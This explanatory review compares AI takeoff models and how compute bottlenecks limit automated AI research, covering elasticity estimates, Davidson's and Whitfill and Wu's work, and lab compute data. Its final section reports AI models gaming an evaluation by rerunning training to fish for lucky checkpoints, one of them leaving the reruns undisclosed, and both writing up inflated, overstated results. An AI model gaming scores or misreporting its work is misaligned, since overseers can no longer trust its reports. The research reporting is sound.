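METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately cautious assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The result suggests that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even without the large gains in coding and research taste that drive the AI Futures Model.

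The older approach gives similar dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the FTM with current data puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings put it in 2034. The models differ more on how developers will use their chips than on when AGI will arrive.

### How much a different division would change

A one-time change in training's share of the chips has a fairly small effect when compute is growing quickly. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, halving the share used for training delays a training run by a little over three months, and cutting it to a tenth of its previous level delays the run by eleven months. By comparison, the lower AGI requirement in the Crunch Time update brought full automation forward by eight years on its own.

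A lasting slowdown in compute growth matters much more. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled AI's time horizon as depending on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms as depending on investment in compute. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. If time horizons now double every four months, halving compute growth would make them double every eight months. Unlike the AI Futures Model, their model rules out AI improving its own software fast enough to make up for slower compute growth.

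The three-month figure is based on the assumption that chips taken away from training produce nothing of value. In practice a developer would use them for something else, and the value of that use differs between models. In GATE, the chips could run more digital workers or let the existing ones attempt harder tasks. In AI 2027, they would go to experiments, which might speed up research enough to make up for the smaller training run.

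The table compares the four models.

| | FTM with Crunch Time inputs | GATE | AI 2027 compute forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of compute it separates | Training, running AIs, experiments | Training, running AIs | Training, making training data, experiments, running AI researchers, serving customers, monitoring | Training, experiments, running AIs |
| Does ability depend on thinking per task? | Only with an option that lets runtime compute replace training | Yes, up to 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute | No, but long thinking produces training data | Not separately; the time-horizon trend includes it |
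| Who decides the division? | Preset growth rates and caps | A planner that maximises consumption over time | Dean's best guess for each period | Assumptions about how companies behave |
| How does the division move the result? | Faster growth in training's share helps bring full automation forward from 2040 to late 2034 | Extra thinking lets AI do every task after a training run 2.5 OOMs smaller; the paper's suggested tests don't vary the exchange rate | A larger share gives experiments almost nine times the compute; Dean gives only one set of shares | The developers expected a smaller effect than from other improvements |

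## Do more AI researchers help if experiments need the same chips?

More AI researchers help, but the benefit shrinks as they take chips away from experiments, because a chip that is running an AI researcher can't train a test model at the same time. A laboratory that gives few of its chips to AI researchers could speed up its work a lot by giving them more. Once the two uses are balanced, moving more chips to AI researchers slows research down. The effect is less clear when better algorithms let the same chips run far more AI researchers. It depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments, and the main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

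Researchers need experiments because they can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help. They usually train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at a larger scale if the result looks good. An AI can suggest the change, write the code and interpret the results, but training the test models takes the same number of chips whether a human or an AI suggested the change.

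### The square-root example

Suppose a laboratory uses some of its research chips to run AI researchers, or agents, and the rest for experiments. A simple model of its speed is:

progress = √(agents' share × experiments' share)

With 10% of the chips running agents, progress is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Raising the agents' share to 20% gives √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so research goes a third faster. If agents already have half the chips, moving another 10% of the chips to them slows progress by 2%, from 0.5 to √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49.

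Research goes fastest when the laboratory uses half its chips to run agents and half to run experiments. It still goes at more than 90% of that speed with anywhere from 30% to 70% of the chips running agents.

In this model, longer thinking reduces research progress by less than it reduces the agents' output. If each task takes an agent ten times as much thinking, the agents get a tenth as much done, but the laboratory can run as many experiments as before. Progress falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the best split of chips between agents and experiments is still half and half.

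### Poor and good substitutes

The square root includes an assumption about how easily agents' work can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much a cost-minimizing company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay and the company then uses 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is zero, the company keeps the same mix at any price, because more of one input is useless without more of the other.

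The square root has an elasticity of exactly 1. For any other elasticity σ, the usual formula is:

progress = [½ × A^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the amount of work the agents do and E is the amount of experimenting. The table shows how the results depend on the elasticity. In the last column, the laboratory starts with a balanced split and gets a hundred times as much work from its agents without taking any chips from experiments, for example because better algorithms reduce the compute each agent needs.

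| Elasticity | Agents' share rises from 10% to 20% | Agents' share rises from 50% to 60% | A hundred times the agents' work, same experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% faster | 20% slower | No change |
| 0.5 | 78% faster | 4% slower | 2 times as fast |
| 1 | 33% faster | 2% slower | 10 times as fast |
| 2 | 13% faster | 1% slower | 30 times as fast |

If the elasticity is below 1, research has a maximum speed, however many agents work on it. At 0.5, the maximum is twice the starting speed, and multiplying the agents' work by 100 brings research very close to it. If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no maximum.

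The elasticity also determines how a laboratory should divide its chips between agents and experiments as agents need less compute to run. Suppose agents become a hundred times as efficient. If the elasticity is 0.5, the laboratory should cut the agents' share of the chips to about 9%. If it is 2, the laboratory should give them 99%. The AI 2027 forecast, in which experiments get a growing share of compute while AI researchers stay at 6%, makes more sense if AI researchers and experiments are poor substitutes.

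### How Davidson allowed for experiments in 2023

In the FTM, neither people nor AIs can replace experiments. The model reserves a fixed share of tasks in the wider economy and in hardware research for machines and equipment. In software research, Davidson gives that role to the physical compute used for experiments. Software research therefore has a maximum speed for any stock of chips, even with unlimited AGIs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but don't raise this limit, because the FTM measures experiments in physical FLOP.

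Davidson had little evidence about how strict such limits are. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. He guessed that they would raise the output of the whole economy only about sixfold.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he also lowered his chance of a self-sustaining software acceleration from about 85% to 65% because of two objections: researchers might need more chips for experiments, and progress might require ever larger models. If either objection is right, some of the past improvement in algorithms happened only because computing power was growing too, and progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. The drop implies about a one in four chance that these obstacles would stop an acceleration that would otherwise have happened.

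Even so, Davidson expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down. His main reason was that AGIs would increase the work going into software research more than tenfold. He acknowledged that progress could be delayed by experiments that need a lot of compute, or by having to repeat training runs that last several months. Extra chips would only partly solve the problem of long training runs, because researchers would still have to wait for each run to finish.

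### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute that could produce its research. Under that assumption, the elasticity can be estimated from how much the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose and compute got cheaper.

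In their model, algorithms improve at this rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is algorithm quality and F is research effort, which combines labour and experiments. θ is a constant, φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. Once AIs can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, which increases F.

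If the elasticity is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without new chips as long as φ + λ exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, F eventually reaches a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if φ alone exceeds 1. If φ were above 1, even a fixed team of people would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, AI research accelerates with an elasticity of 2 but not with one of 0.5.

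They estimated the elasticity in two ways. The first uses the total compute available for research as the input that works alongside labour. The second uses the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. A company with as much research compute as training compute can run one experiment at full size. If its training runs then grow tenfold, it needs ten times as much research compute to run one.

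| Data and method | Elasticity, counting total research compute | Elasticity, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper estimates that AI researchers could replace experiments fairly easily if compute is measured in total, but hardly at all if it is measured in frontier-sized experiments. For the frontier measure, the main estimate of the elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

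The two versions differ because compute got much cheaper while training runs got much larger. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell relative to wages, as you would expect if compute can replace people. But training runs grew so fast that each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, so more researchers probably couldn't replace them.

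Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their headcounts include staff who don't do research. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but changing how they calculated compute prices reduced the total-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the dividing line of 1, but not clearly, given the margin of error.

The weakest data are on research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the estimate for those experiments depends entirely on changes in headcount, wages and prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over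 time.

Epoch AI's estimates for the same year suggest that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on research compute as on final training runs, which is a very different ratio. Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of training. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity wouldn't be affected, but it could be if that factor changed over time.

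*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It concludes from the limited data that software alone couldn't drive an intelligence explosion if the compute for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether it has to.

Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth the size of the final training run, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Using smaller tests doesn't remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's model if AIs are no better than people at drawing conclusions from them. But if AIs keep getting better at this, the number of useful experiments can grow without new chips.

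### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Davidson returned to the problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. He was answering an argument from Epoch AI based on other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is now.

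The table shows the maximum speed for other elasticities. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight, as in the formula above.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson thought these were too low for AI research. An elasticity of 0.7 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips couldn't make progress even ten times as fast. He found that implausible because they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run more of them at small scale and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory doesn't have comparable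 options. He thought the elasticity for AI research was most likely between 0.83 and 1.

The economic estimates also come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. And they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

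Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take years to reorganise around a sudden abundance of labour. Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AGIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

His most direct challenge to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, this doesn't count as an increase in experiments, because the same improvement makes the largest models more capable, and the test models have to become more capable as well.

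Davidson replied that researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their chips. He also pointed out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago. If these were essential, he argued, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is fairly good evidence that frontier-sized experiments aren't a strict limit. But the number of researchers also grew a lot in that time, so we can't tell from this how much adding researchers alone would speed up progress.

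Davidson concluded that a compute bottleneck probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages, while AI multiplies total research labour by 10 to 1,000. The formula only partly supports this. With an elasticity of 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research 6 times as fast, compared with 10 times in the square-root model. A thousandfold increase makes it 10 times as fast instead of 32, which is already a large difference. A hundred-thousandfold increase makes it 20 times as fast instead of 316.

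He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. His 65% estimate in 2023 was for a less demanding outcome, which only required progress to keep accelerating, so the lower number doesn't mean he had become more sceptical.

A few months later, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimated a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are roughly consistent with the Crunch Time update, where five orders of magnitude is between four and five years of progress at twelvefold yearly growth.

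Some newer models leave this problem out. Tadepalli's model of accelerating AI research doesn't include experiments as a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that compute for experiments could strongly complement research labour, but leaves the division of compute among its uses to later work. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs to better algorithms, and a shortage of either can hold research back.

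### What laboratories do with their chips

Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to experiments and other research. AI agents did little of the research then, so running them took hardly any chips away from experiments.

OpenAI's use of agents has since grown quickly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that agents worked fewer total hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

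OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the median researcher's AI use had reached $2,400 a day at list prices by October. METR's NanoGPT test valued 16 hours of research labour at $2,500, so a day of the median researcher's AI use costs nearly as much as two days of a person's work. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

It is hard to tell from these figures what share of the research chips the agents use. If 2,000 people spent an average of $2,400 on each of 250 working days, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI has far more chips now, which would make the share smaller. But the average could be much higher than the median, because some users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

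If agents do use well under half of the research chips, the square-root model suggests that OpenAI could speed up its research by giving them more chips. However, the model assumes that agents can do all the thinking, which they can't yet. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

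People also still guide much of the successful work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

So far, the growth in agents hasn't crowded out experiments at OpenAI. Among researchers who run experiments, the number per person reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot, so agents may not be the reason for the record. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

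An incident that month suggests that OpenAI's research chips are scarce. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. The number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models. If OpenAI's researchers can find other uses for chips that quickly, every chip that runs an agent probably has a competing use.

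Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that research speeds up much less than researchers' productivity rises. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a METR evaluation which found that Anthropic's capabilities progressed twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Staff informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive. If the experiments stayed the same, twelve times as much labour would make research 3.5 times as fast in the square-root model and 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

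The doubling is closer to the result expected if labour and chips are poor substitutes, but it is weak evidence that they are. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and AI may have sped up coding without helping much with other work. METR also noted that the public report left out most of the evidence METR found most informative. If Anthropic had more chips for experiments in 2026 than in 2025, the extra labour achieved even less than the doubling suggests.

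Chips for experiments are also of little use if agents choose poor experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can make a machine learning discovery on their own. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run 125 chips for a day, and asked each to invent a training method for the stage after pretraining. It compared the results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that work.

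GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models used some of their chips to repeat nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up. More chips would have allowed more of these repeats without making the methods better.

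GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method during training, got the highest score of the models by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The write-ups from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made the results look better and more original than they were, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check all of the write-ups. A lab that ran many more such agents would need more people to check their work, as well as more chips for their experiments.
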